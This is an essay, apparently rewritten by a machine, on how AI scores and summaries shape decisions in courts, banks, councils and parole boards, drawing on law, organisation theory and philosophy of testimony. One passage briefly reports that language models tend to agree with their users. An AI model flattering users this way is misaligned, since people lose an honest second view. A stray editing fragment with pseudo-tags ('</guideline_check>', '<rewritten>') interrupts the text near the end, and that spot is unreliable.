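In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld Loomis's sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS risk scores. A judge may consider a score when setting the conditions of probation, for instance, but not when deciding whether to send an offender to prison or how severe the sentence should be. The score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings, among them that the maker keeps its method secret, that the score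 describes groups and not individuals, and that some studies suggest it overstates the risk posed by minority offenders.

Loomis lost largely because the trial judge said, after Loomis had challenged the sentence, that it "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. This answers the counterfactual test, but the only evidence is the decision-maker's own statement. The statement is still believable, because the COMPAS report itself listed twelve earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody from parole, which would have worried most judges without any score.

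Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but wanted a clearer distinction between "considering" a score, meaning weighing it with other factors, which judges may do, and "relying" on it, which they may not. Judges probably cannot follow that instruction. The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin, quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, pointed out that, other things being equal, a high score will make a minimum sentence much less likely.

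Another member of the court, Shirley Abrahamson, complained that the judges had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The court had also turned down a brief from the company that made COMPAS, even though, she wrote, "the court needed all the help it could get."

*Loomis* does not apply to lending, but a bank could adopt the same rule. Mr Lang's officer would have to write down a reason that did not depend on the score, such as a missed payment in 2023. She could probably find one in two minutes, since almost every file contains something unfavourable. A rule requiring independent reasons works much better if the officer has to record them before she sees the score.

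### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten the part on automated decisions. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Whoever applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was based on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. If a significant decision is solely automated, the organisation must tell the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These provisions have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

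The Act has a much easier test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are not "entirely automated" if the process includes an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision. The wording does not seem to require anyone to use that opportunity.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, has proposed what "meaningful" should require elsewhere. According to the draft guidance in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

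- look at the decision while there is still time to change it
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the authority to alter it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits
- take account of the data behind the decision.

Meaningful human involvement requires someone to review every decision, because spot checks leave some people with no review at all. Designing the system does not count as involvement. A manager who checks clocking-in records before warning an employee about lateness is meaningfully involved, but a bank that raises credit limits automatically and reviews a case only when the customer complains is not.

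Mr Lang's officer had the authority to approve the loan and looked at his file in time. But she could not know the logic behind the score, because its maker keeps that logic secret, and two minutes is very little time to weigh the data. By the ICO's criteria, the bank probably made a solely automated decision. If so, Mr Lang can ask the bank for human intervention, and the officer would then have to do more than read the score.

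British guidance also places the decision with a different organisation. In the insurance example in the ICO's *What is ADM?*, the risk score is profiling and setting a premium from it is the automated decision, whereas in *SCHUFA* the score itself was the decision. If the ICO's approach holds for lending, the bank would owe Mr Lang the explanation but the agency would have the details, which is the difficulty that worried the CJEU. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* (2026) reports that the draft calls for "decision-specific information about the actual outcome". To provide it, the bank would presumably have to require the agency's cooperation in their contract.

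If the officer had spent an hour on the file and then followed the score, Mr Lang would lose these safeguards. Huq (2026) stresses in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the outcome. For public authorities, Huq turns to the older *Tameside* duty, which requires a decision-maker to take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to decide properly. That duty suits the case of a council panel that accepts a score without asking what it means, but it does not bind a private bank.

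The ICO's position could still change. Its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code is also coming, and courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

### Where the legal rules and the three tests part

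Each legal rule resembles one or more of the three tests for an operative premise, but none of them matches the working definition.

| Legal rule | What matters | Closest test | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SCHUFA* | Whether lenders draw strongly on the score | Default | The rule can use evidence of what lenders usually do; the test looks at one decision |
| *Loomis* | Whether other reasons independently support the sentence | Counterfactual and citation | A score can influence a judge who has enough other reasons |
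| UK Act | Whether a person was meaningfully involved | Default | A reviewer can study the case and still leave one claim unchecked |

The last difference matters most in practice. If a panel debates a recommendation but accepts, without checking, an AI summary's report that the claimant missed appointments, people have clearly taken part in the decision. The claimant may then have no special right to challenge how that report became a premise of the decision.

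Applicants may have a stronger legal claim if nobody reads their applications. If a model ranks applicants for a hardship grant and the panel has time to read only 40 applications, no human considers the person ranked 41st. Her lawyer could plausibly argue that the ranking was a solely automated refusal. She might then have a right to human intervention that the fortieth applicant, whose form the panel read and rejected, does not have.

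Probably none of these rules would cover the claims about football supporters in Birmingham. The claims described a crowd, not an identifiable person, and the police and the safety group reached their own conclusions.

Legislators have some reason to draw a cruder line between advice and decision than a philosopher would, because regulators can check a bank's refusal rates or an officer's training, but not whether a particular sentence in a summary persuaded the officer.

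### The AI Act and human oversight

The EU's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, requires human oversight of high-risk systems whether or not the machine decides alone. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Most systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness are classed as high-risk, so the Act covers Mr Lang's score even if the officer studies it carefully before deciding.

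Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it, especially when a system gives information or recommendations for a human decision. Awareness is a modest safeguard, since explaining the typical errors to Skitka's students reduced only one of the two kinds of error.

The Act's high-risk duties do not yet protect Mr Lang. They were due to start applying in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus had postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, borrowers in the EU depend mainly on the GDPR and the two CJEU judgments.

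### Can human review legitimise an unchecked output?

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies expect. The requirement then makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt and shifts the blame to the official at the end of the process, who may have had little chance of spotting the fault.

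The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, has found signs of the same thing in private firms. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, many employers told the ICO that their recruitment software only supported human decisions, but the evidence suggested that humans often had no meaningful involvement. The employers may have believed what they said, because a recruiter who clicks "reject" beside each name may feel that she is deciding.

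The best reply is that human review sometimes works, and organisations can test when it does. Call workers in Allegheny County, who had other information about each family, departed from wrong scores more often than from right ones. Mr Lang's bank could test whether its officers do as well by mixing into their work 50 invented applications from clearly sound borrowers, with the scores deliberately lowered. If the officers refuse 48 of them, their sign-off does very little to correct wrong scores.

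Green would accept much of this. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that using it is justified and that the planned oversight works, and to submit that case for public review. His objection is strongest against rules that only require somebody to be present. It is weaker against the ICO's draft, under which the reviewer's knowledge and power to change the outcome matter. *SCHUFA* avoids part of the problem because the credit agency keeps its duties even when somebody at the bank signs the letter.

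### Company directors and AI advice

Company law has long dealt with people who base decisions on advice they could not have produced themselves. Directors rely on accountants, engineers and lawyers but are responsible for their own decisions. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, asks whether directors may rely on AI in the same way.

In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a statute fully protects directors who rely in good faith on information from the company's officers and employees. They may also rely on outside experts if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence. German courts are stricter. In a leading case, a company's executive board raised capital by a method that turned out to be illegal, and argued that it had trusted a lawyer who sat on the supervisory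 board and whose firm worked on the deal. The court rejected this defence because directors have to check for themselves that expert advice is plausible.

Langenbucher argues that both systems assume a conversation between the board and its adviser. Suppose a board wants to know what the company's shares would sell for if it went public. An analyst might compare listed companies' returns on equity with their share prices relative to book value, and a director can ask why that comparison makes sense. An opaque AI model might base its forecast on the chief executive's looks or the number of coffee shops near the stock exchange, and the board would never know. Revealing the model's variables helps only if the mistake is in them. Langenbucher therefore regards AI as neither an ordinary tool, like a spreadsheet, nor an expert.

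How closely a court should review a board's decision would then depend on how far the matter is a business judgement and how much of it the board has handed over. A board that follows an AI's tip about a promising antibiotic can treat it as a gamble and weigh the risk. If the board appoints a new director because a model picked her, despite its own unease, it has handed over a decision closer to its core duties. Langenbucher does not say exactly what directors should have to do in such cases, and thinks lawyers first need a better account of how people decide with AI.

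The contrast with experts seems a little too sharp, because few directors can follow a tax lawyer's reasoning, and they often check her reputation instead. They can check a forecasting model's record by running it on past share offerings and comparing its forecasts with the prices. That would not explain a forecast, but it would give directors a reasonable basis for judging whether to trust it, at least while market conditions stay similar.

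The Delaware statute may also apply to AI output regardless of whether AI resembles an expert, because it protects a board that relies on what officers and employees present. If a finance director presents a forecast that an AI model wrote, then under the statute's wording the board is relying on her. Whether the board keeps that protection might depend on whether a judge thinks directors acting in good faith would have asked her where the forecast came from.

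## Rival accounts in organisation theory

When a court asks whether a loan officer relied on a credit score, or whether directors could reasonably trust a forecast, it assumes that somebody received information, reasoned from it and then decided. Simon's account of decision premises assumes the same order. Other organisation theorists think that these steps often happen in a different order, or that it is a mistake to look for a person who reasons. Four of their accounts explain things about AI outputs that Simon's leaves out.

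### Luhmann: decisions that lead to decisions

Luhmann took the term "decision premise" from Simon but used it differently. In *Organization and Decision*, Luhmann (2018) describes organisations as systems of decisions that keep producing further decisions.

In this theory, a decision is a communication that also conveys that there were alternatives, rather than an event in somebody's mind (Grothe-Hammer, 2022, *The Communicative Constitution of the World*). "We are hiring Khan" is a decision if the people who hear it understand that the firm could have hired Jones. Decisions are fragile because they remind people of the rejected option, which invites objections. Friends can ignore one another's decisions about where to eat, but in an organisation, ignoring a decision can itself count as a decision, and a manager may demand reasons for it.

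Some decisions become premises for later ones by settling who reports to whom, who holds which post, and which rules and goals apply. Luhmann calls the rules and goals decision programmes. A conditional programme has the form "if this, then that", such as the rule at Ms Reed's council to hold a payment if the fraud score is above 0.25. A goal-based (or "purposive") programme sets an aim and leaves the means open, such as the council's goal of getting money to people in need within a day. An official who pays Ms Reed despite her score of 0.31 has broken the rule but may have served the goal well. Some premises were never decided on by anyone, such as an unspoken norm against embarrassing a colleague, and Luhmann calls these the organisation's culture.

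Simon could describe each link in such a chain, but Luhmann also explains why the chain continues when all the people in it change. The panel's decision to hold a payment becomes a premise for the clerk who writes to Ms Reed and for the caseworker who asks for her papers, and neither needs to know what the panel members thought. The theory also explains how the planning committee can treat Mill Lane as dry although every member remembers the floods. It covers premises that lapse, too. If officials stop applying the threshold, Grothe-Hammer would say that it is no longer a premise for the time being, even if it is still in the policy manual.

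Simon's and Luhmann's theories share a vocabulary, but Lukas (2022), in *Programmiertes Entscheiden*, considers their aims incompatible. Lukas points out that Simon wanted to study human behaviour empirically and reproduce its rules of thumb in a computer program, the General Problem Solver, whereas Luhmann modelled his theory on legal decisions. An experiment on how people reason with a score therefore tests Simon's ideas much more directly than Luhmann's.

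### AI as a decision programme

Roth and Lien (2026), in *When programmes disagree about programmes*, propose thinking of AI in organisations as a decision programme instead of a tool or an agent. They focus mainly on what happens when different organisations' programmes respond to one another. A credit agency's scoring programme, for example, can shape the lending programmes of many banks, which anticipate its scores and adapt to them.

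Suppose Mr Lang's bank raises its cutoff to 85% because it expects its rivals to turn away weaker applicants, who will then apply to it. The rivals see their own applicants getting worse and raise their cutoffs too. Soon nobody with a score of 84% can borrow anywhere, although no bank initially thought such people were bad risks. The premise account can explain each bank's decision about Mr Lang, but it less easily explains the common cutoff, which arose from what the banks expected of one another.

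Roth and Lien illustrate their idea with an exchange between two chatbots, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, about poems written in computer code. One poem is a short program that defines something called "love" and immediately throws it as an error. Nothing in the program handles the error, so it would crash. At first both chatbots gave broadly emotional readings of the poem. After Roth and Lien showed each chatbot the other's interpretations of several poems, the two took opposing roles. Gemini presented the crash as a sacrifice that let the feeling live, while ChatGPT replied that the program simply had no instructions for dealing with love. Further messages made the disagreement more rigid.

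As Roth and Lien say, this exchange is an illustration, not a test. They chose which replies to pass on, introduced sociological concepts, controlled none of the models' settings and did not systematically repeat the exchange. Both chatbots agreed that Luhmann's theory described what had happened between them, but Roth and Lien give this no weight because language models tend to agree with their users. The exchange shows that two models can entrench a disagreement when people keep prompting them, but not how often this happens. The models that Kim and colleagues tested often had the opposite problem of making the same mistakes as one another.

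The word "programme" also fits some parts of an AI system better than others. The council decided on the threshold of 0.25 and can repeal it, so the threshold is a conditional programme in Luhmann's sense. But nobody at the council decided on the calculation that gave Ms Reed's application a score of 0.31. Kumar and colleagues, in another conceptual article from 2026, see this as the important change. They argue that AI moves the premises of decisions into training pipelines, model designs and threshold settings, where people find them harder to discuss and contest, even as outputs and performance figures become easier to see. Software updates can also change these premises. If a supplier updates the fraud model in March, the council could treat identical applications from February and April differently, even though the wording of its policy has not changed.

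In a third conceptual article from 2026, Liu predicts that organisations which use algorithms for a long time will shift from goals towards rules. Liu calls this programme drift and divides it into three stages. First, the organisation adopts an algorithm as an aid, which favours whatever people can specify exactly. Rules then multiply as the organisation formalises more of its work. Finally, the goals fade because the rules have displaced them from daily operations. Rules have the advantage at every stage because they are easier than goals to write as code, measure and apply on a large scale.

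At Ms Reed's council, the drift might begin with the rule "hold claims above 0.25". The council would add separate rules for claimants with children and for people who had recently moved. Later it would start judging its staff by how many of these rules they had followed, though its website would still give the aim as getting money to people in need.

Managers often hope for the reverse, that algorithms will take over routine decisions and free people for strategic ones. Liu thinks this arrangement is possible but unstable, because the algorithms take up people's attention while human judgement becomes less competent and less legitimate.

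Liu offers no measurements to support the argument, and field studies done for other purposes give mixed evidence. Allegheny County introduced a new rule, the "mandatory screen-in", together with an algorithm. But the Colorado teams got a similar score without such a rule, and Virginia's judges seem to have used their scores less over time. Language models may also weaken the mechanism, because an official can ask one to find the applicants for whom a week's delay would be worst, without first turning that goal into rules. In a separate article, Liu stresses that AI lets organisations rewrite their own premises, including their rules for changing rules. Both articles build on Luhmann, so a council evidently can't tell from his theory alone whether to expect rigidity or constant revision.

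Luhmann's theory suggests why an AI output can take an expert's place. In *Is AI a functional equivalent to expertise in organizations and decision-making?*, Billi and Labraña treat expertise as a function within an organisation and ask whether AI could perform it. Experts give an organisation a stable picture of the facts, keep it up to date, and make decisions legitimate because other people recognise their authority. Billi and Labraña think that AI handles data and speed well but falls short on context, long-term strategy and legitimacy. Their doubts about strategy date from early 2025 and may already be out of date. Legitimacy is different because it depends on whom people are willing to defer to. In Birmingham the safety group deferred to the police, and it received Copilot's output only as claims by the police.

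### Models that help to create what they describe

The French sociologist Michel Callon calls a science performative when it helps to bring about the reality it describes. *Making Choices Rational* applies this idea to Simon's account of a decision as an individual's choice among alternatives according to their consequences. The article argues that organisation theorists and AI researchers share this account, that vendors use it to advertise software, and that organisations which use the software may come to decide in the way Simon described.

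James March thought that people often decide by asking what someone in their position should do in a given situation, without calculating consequences. An official who thinks this way might hold Ms Reed's payment because careful officials hold flagged claims, without ever forming a view on whether she is dishonest.

The premise account starts with a decision and explains what went into it. Performativity concerns how the matter became that kind of decision in the first place. Before the council bought its tool, an emergency payment may have resulted from a conversation at a counter. Now the council chooses between paying and holding, given a stated probability of fraud.

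Some of the evidence in *Making Choices Rational* comes from a health insurer that was introducing AI to process reimbursement claims. The system reads invoices and can check them against the insurer's contract with a doctors' association, a contract that clerks used to take months to learn. A team leader said that new employees could now be "fully operational within a week" because they needed less expertise. If so, the software is producing the kind of decision-maker it was designed for, someone who receives information and acts on it. But the article also reports that the automatic checks ran only sporadically and that clerks still relied on their own knowledge, so the team leader was partly describing a hope. Interviews at one firm can't show that a theory changed how its staff decide. The article also analyses vendors' advertisements, which are even weaker evidence because they mainly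 show what vendors think buyers want to hear.

A model's predictions can also shape the data that seem to confirm them, which is a narrower form of self-confirmation. Suppose a council has two districts, North and South, each producing 1,000 claims a year, 50 of them fraudulent. Officials have time to check 800 claims. Out of habit, they check 600 in North and find 30 frauds, and check 200 in South and find 10. A model that learns from the frauds they found will rate North as three times as risky as South. The council therefore sends three quarters of the next year's checks to North, and again finds 30 frauds there and 10 in South. The results match the prediction every year, although fraud is equally common in both districts.

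The council could escape this loop by dividing the number of frauds it found by the number of claims it checked, which gives 5% in both districts. Such a loop is easy to break once somebody looks at the right figures, but a gradual change in what officials think a decision is would be much harder to spot, and harder to prove.

### Decisions that come before their reasons

In the late 1960s Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen watched an American university search for a new dean. None of the candidates got the job, which went to the head of the search committee. In 1972 they published a model of how such outcomes arise in what they called organised anarchies, which are organisations with unclear aims, methods that their own members don't understand, and participants who come and go.

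In Cohen, March and Olsen's garbage can model, problems, solutions and people move around an organisation separately until an occasion for a decision, such as a budget meeting, brings some of them together. A solution may have been proposed before anyone had a problem for it to solve, and the result can depend on who attends. In their computer simulations, most decisions did not resolve a problem. Some were made before the relevant problem came up, and others after it had moved to another meeting.

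An office can adopt AI without having a particular question for it to answer. Suppose a council buys a language model because neighbouring councils have one, and managers ask staff to find uses for it. A member of the grants committee tries it on the hardship grants, so the committee has the model's answers when it meets. If that member had been on holiday that week, the committee would have decided without them.

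The psychologist Karl Weick developed the concept of sensemaking, which concerns how people build a plausible account of a confusing situation, often after they have begun to act. An AI output can help with this by giving a committee words for what the committee has already done, even if the output changes no decision. *Making Choices Rational* mentions a study of the chipmaker Intel, whose strategy had changed long before management formally decided to change it. A report that arrived in time for the formal decision could have looked like the basis for that decision.

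An output can also strengthen people's commitment to a choice. The Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson argued that weighing options carefully can hinder action, and that people are more willing to act when offered one favoured option and one clearly inferior one. A chief executive could ask a language model to draft the inferior option. ChatGPT's one-line rationales gave officials a justification for cancelling many humanities grants they would probably have cancelled anyway.

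The premise account can accommodate such outputs only as premises that failed the counterfactual test. The rival accounts give them a function of their own, as justification or as a symbol of diligence. But Cohen, March and Olsen claimed only that their model describes any organisation part of the time. It poorly describes a benefits office that applies the same threshold to thousands of claims.

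### Whether AI only looks rational

If organisations discover what they want partly by arguing and acting, a system that needs a fixed objective from the start may end that discovery too early. Jemielniak, in *The Optimization Trap*, uses the garbage can model and Simon's work to argue that AI often makes organisations' decisions less rational even as it improves their predictions. In his view, AI looks rational because it is consistent, fast, numerical and good at prediction. But consistency does not help if the rule is wrong, and good predictions are of little use to an organisation that needs to reconsider its assumptions.

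Jemielniak describes four ways in which the damage happens. The first is that a measurable proxy replaces the real goal. An American health-care algorithm used patients' predicted costs to measure how much care they needed. Less money had historically been spent on Black patients than on others who were equally ill, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. The second is automation bias. The third is the loss of context, as when a welfare system demands a fixed address from a homeless person. The last is the suppression of what he calls reflexive judgement, an organisation's capacity to question its own premises. An employee can dispute a manager's reasons for denying her a promotion, but people are less inclined to dispute a score, because it looks like a measurement.

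In a reply in the same journal, *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, Przegalinska accepts that all four problems are real but rejects the general conclusion. She observes that Jemielniak does not say who holds the "widespread faith" in AI he describes, and that many of the scholars he cites are themselves critics of algorithms. She also argues that he compares AI with an idealised human judgement. The garbage can model describes organisations that decide badly for political reasons, and research on the Challenger space shuttle disaster showed how routines and culture can stop people from recognising that something is going wrong. Simon, whom Jemielniak cites in support of human judgement, spent much of his career trying to extend it with computers.

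Przegalinska thinks the documented failures call for better design and governance. She adds that formal systems can help organisations question themselves, because they make patterns of decisions visible and open to challenge. In her view, whether people do this better with algorithms than without them is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed.

The health-care algorithm is evidence for both accounts. Its use of costs looked precise and well calibrated, which helped hide what it left out, as Jemielniak says. But researchers could show the error because the algorithm applied one rule to everybody, and they could not have audited thousands of doctors' hunches in the same way.

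On AI in general, Przegalinska has the better argument. Showing that AI makes decisions less rational requires comparing them with similar decisions made without it, and most of Jemielniak's cases are failures with no such comparison. Where researchers have made one, the results vary. Risk scores seem to have helped children in Colorado but not public safety in Virginia. Jemielniak is more persuasive about scores that have a built-in value judgement, like the fraud threshold, when nobody using them knows that there was a choice to make. He also says that AI can't question whether people have framed the problem correctly. That is true of a scoring tool. A current language model will criticise the framing of a question if asked, but a committee that has never doubted its target is unlikely to ask.

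### What people do with an output

Researchers who study people at work find instead that an output has little effect until somebody works out what it means for the job at hand. *Making Choices Rational* describes a study of car manufacturing in which project leaders expected AI warnings about machinery to prompt individual workers to act quickly, but the workers had to coordinate with others, which often caused delays. Research from the 1990s on medical expert systems, which applied rules that specialists had written, likewise found that the systems' decisions did not lead straight to action. Jemielniak cites the sociologist Angèle Christin's comparison of web journalism and criminal justice as evidence that professionals often criticise algorithms or shield their work from them instead of simply complying.

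The insurer's clerks had to interpret too, because patients left out information and doctors' offices used their own abbreviations. A clerk has to work out what an invoice means before applying any rule to it.

The premise account starts with a claim that a decision-making body takes as given, and practice studies show people producing that claim. The Colorado teams discussed a score out of 20 and ignored the probability on the same screen. The intelligence officers Waardenburg studied turned a map of coloured squares into advice that managers would follow. In both cases, someone who knew only the software's output would have been wrong about the premise.

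But local interpretation can explain only what people see. A researcher could sit for a year with the panel that reads only the top 40 of 400 hardship applications, describe its discussions accurately and still miss the ranking, which mattered most to the other 360 applicants. The Kentucky case also fits this account poorly, because a single official recommendation made judges across the state more lenient on average.

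### Whether premises come before decisions

Luhmann agrees with Simon that a premise comes before the decisions that build on it, but in his account the case for a decision's rationality comes after the decision. The garbage can theorists depart further from Simon because they doubt that a decision has to be about a problem.

An institution may favour a decision before it uses AI output, or it may receive the output first. The Birmingham police already preferred a ban when they sent their first letter known to contain AI-generated claims. In Kentucky, the recommendation came first and the decisions changed.

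A council could find out whether its officials more often consult a language model before or after a decision is made. The model's logs can show when an official asked a question and how often she asked it again. One neutral question before a meeting suggests that she was looking for a premise, while five rewordings afterwards, ending at the first answer that supported the decision, suggest that she was looking for a justification. An experiment would be better evidence. The council could record members' provisional views, withhold the output in a random half of cases and compare the final decisions. If the decisions were similar in both halves, and the decision letters cited the output whenever it was available, its main use would be justification.

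### Whether people or communications decide

In *The undecidability of decision*, Andersen treats decisions as communication to avoid reducing them to an agent's intentions. Grothe-Hammer accepts that communication requires at least two human beings, but holds that nobody can trace its meaning to any one of them. Simon and automation bias researchers, by contrast, study people who reason, well or badly.

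Staff turnover may not settle how much members' minds matter, because Luhmann's theory can account for decisions that change with the staff. If a council replaced a whole panel, the amount by which its decisions on similar claims changed would seem to show how much the members' minds mattered. Judges in Virginia and Kentucky varied enormously in how closely they followed risk tools, which favours the view that minds matter a great deal. But a follower of Luhmann can reply that the choice of personnel is itself a decision premise, so variation between judges is expected. The theory also counts an official's disregard of a rule as another decision.

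A theory that can accommodate either result is not much use for predicting which will occur. Besio (2011), in *Inside organizations and out*, defends systems theory on other grounds, drawing on several empirical studies to argue that it lets researchers question what others take for granted. On that reading, part of this dispute is about what to study, which observations cannot settle.

The choice between these accounts still affects what an organisation does about a misleading output. Someone who thinks people decide will train the panel to be sceptical of fraud scores, while someone who thinks communications decide will redesign the cover sheet or require the letter to Ms Reed to give a reason other than her score.

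### Observations that could favour one account

Several of the other disagreements are open to evidence, though most of the studies would take years.

| Account | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Decisions change when the council withholds the output at random | Decisions stay the same, but letters cite the output anyway |
| Drift from goals to rules | Rules multiply after an algorithm arrives, and staff cite goals less often | Similar offices without algorithms change just as much |
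| Performativity | Managers who use a tool start listing options and probabilities in decisions where it plays no part | They do so only where the software requires it |
| Garbage can | The use of an output depends on who attended and what else was on the agenda | Similar cases get similar treatment whoever attends |
| Practice | The same tool under the same rule has very different effects in different offices | Effects follow the tool and the rule, wherever people use them |

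Allegheny County and Colorado responded differently to similar risk scores, but the comparison does not fully test the practice account. Only Allegheny had an approval rule, so either the rule or local interpretation could explain the difference. To separate the two, a state could give a dozen counties the same tool and randomly assign six of them an approval rule. If those six responded to the scores in similar ways, the rule would explain most of the difference. If their responses still varied, researchers would need to observe how the teams used the scores.

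## Philosophical objections about reasons, authority and responsibility

Experiments can show whether an AI output changes an institution's decisions, but not whether the institution ought to use it. Four objections from philosophy and organisation studies apply even if the outputs are usually right. They concern who vouches for a claim, what reasons an institution owes people, whether calculation can replace judgement, and who is responsible for the result.

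An invented case helps to test these objections. Daniel Hale has served eight years for armed robbery and asks a three-member parole board to release him. A risk model gives him a 24% chance of committing a serious violent offence within three years. About 24 of every 100 released prisoners with this score went on to commit such an offence, and the model's forecasts have been better than the board members' own. But the model combines several hundred variables, and neither the board nor the supplier can say why Mr Hale scored 24% instead of 12%. The board refuses parole to anyone above 20%, so he stays in prison.

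### Whether a model can give its word

People know many things only because somebody told them. Philosophers call this testimony, and they include everyday remarks as well as evidence in court. An objection to the board's use of the score starts from what testimony requires:

1. The board cannot work out Mr Hale's risk for itself, so it has to take the figure on somebody's word.
2. To give your word is to answer for a claim, by offering grounds when asked and taking the blame if you were careless.
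3. A model cannot answer for anything.
4. The board therefore has nobody's word for the 24% and should not rely on it.

*AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) finds three assumptions behind the common view that machines cannot testify. A testifier must intend to tell people something, must be open to criticism as a responsible thinker, and must be someone who can betray people's trust, as a bridge's engineers can but the bridge itself cannot. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and colleagues, 2025) bases the objection on responsibility. Following Robert Brandom, it treats asserting something as an action and argues that only moral agents can give and evaluate reasons. If machines cannot be responsible for their actions, they cannot be responsible for the quality of their claims. This matters because, as the forum post *LLM-generated text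 is not testimony* points out, most of what people tell one another is hard to check independently.

The objection's weak point is its assumption that the board must take the figure on somebody's word. Someone who reads a thermometer learns the temperature without being told it. Faria (2024), in *Can Conversational AIs Testify?*, describes the orthodox view that chatbots are not witnesses but at most instruments from which people can gain knowledge. Freiman discusses a similar case from Elizabeth Fricker, who calls automated announcements at railway stations "fake testimony". A passenger who finds out that the voice is automated still has good grounds for believing that her train is late.

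The board can rely on the model's past results in the same way. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) is mainly about AI systems' reports of their own inner states, but it also argues that people who act on AI outputs already treat them as evidence and so should assess them consistently. These people routinely adjust their trust to the subject, the difficulty of the task and the system's track record.

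Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that users should treat a reliable AI system's output as one reason among others, not as a replacement for their own reasons. The argument for replacement is that if a source is more accurate than you are, mixing in your own opinion will probably make the result worse. Lange rejects this view because the system may lack something the user knows, and because an opaque system gives few signs of when it is failing. He says users should withhold or reconsider their deference if the question is outside the field in which the system was tested, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if an equally reliable source disagrees, or if they have information that the system plausibly did not consider.

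Suppose Mr Hale had a stroke last month and can no longer walk unaided, but the model's data on him are a year old. A board that let the model's output replace its own reasons would still have to use the 24% figure, while Lange's account would allow the board to reconsider.

The two policies overlap, because Lange also tells users to defer when none of his exceptions applies. The exception for new information is the hardest to apply, since people can nearly always think of something a model might have missed. Most of the bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A stroke, unlike a firm handshake, is a good reason to depart from the score, but a board may need to record its reasons and check the results to learn which of its exceptions are sound.

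text's absence of one, so none needs fixing.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Ferrario, Termine and Facchini argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that predictive accuracy does not give an AI system genuine expertise. According to the University of Zurich's summary of the paper, they think such systems can hold only weak authority, and only in certain contexts. A board can accept this and still use an AI system's score, just as people use a thermometer's reading without considering the thermometer an expert.

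Prose is harder to treat as an instrument reading. The risk model estimates the same thing every time, so the board can count how often it has been right. Suppose an AI summary of Mr Hale's file also tells the board that "He has shown no remorse." A psychologist may have written that in Mr Hale's second year and withdrawn it in his sixth. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that language models inherit traces of human testimony but not a speaker's standing. It predicts that they will preserve the general patterns of a practice more consistently than the source of a claim or the evidence against it. If so, the board should trace the remark about remorse to its author before using it.

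Freiman proposes a new category, "AI-testimony", for statements that a system produces without a person's direct involvement and that people experience much like human speech. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new categories help much with the important questions, such as when to rely on a system. Bell wants philosophers to reason about an AI as if it were a human testifier, while remembering where the comparison fails. Bell's approach is more practical for the board, which could ask the same questions about the summary that it would ask a colleague, starting with where the remark came from, without assuming that anyone had meant to vouch for it.

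The case officer can still vouch that the model gave Mr Hale a score of 24%, that his data were correct and that such scores have been accurate, though she cannot vouch that he is dangerous. Sparrow and colleagues warn that AI can make it impossible to attribute a claim to any human, or can lead to people being blamed for claims they never made. A report that states exactly what the officer is vouching for helps to avoid both problems.

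### Reasons the board does not have

Even if the board has good grounds for believing the 24%, Mr Hale can object that it has not told him why he must stay in prison:

1. A public body that restricts someone's freedom owes him its reasons.
2. It can give him only reasons that it understands.
3. Nobody on the board understands why the model gave him 24%.
4. When the board decides on the basis of the score, it therefore fails to give him what it owes.

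*Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) argues that good results are not enough to justify power over people. We have to ask what the power is used for, how it is used and who has the right to use it. Suppose one person governs three others wisely but answers to nobody. He could still wrong them, and they are not his equals if they can't hold him to account. By this reasoning, a board with perfectly calibrated scores would still owe Mr Hale an account that he could challenge.

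Defenders of the score can reply that parole boards have always relied on judgements nobody could fully explain. A prison psychologist who has interviewed 2,000 men may feel that something is wrong about Mr Hale without being able to say what. Even if she gives a reason, it may not be what influenced her, because people often justify their judgements afterwards. Few people would forbid the board from listening to her. The board can explain why it trusts her, and it can explain its trust in the model in the same way, with better figures to support it.

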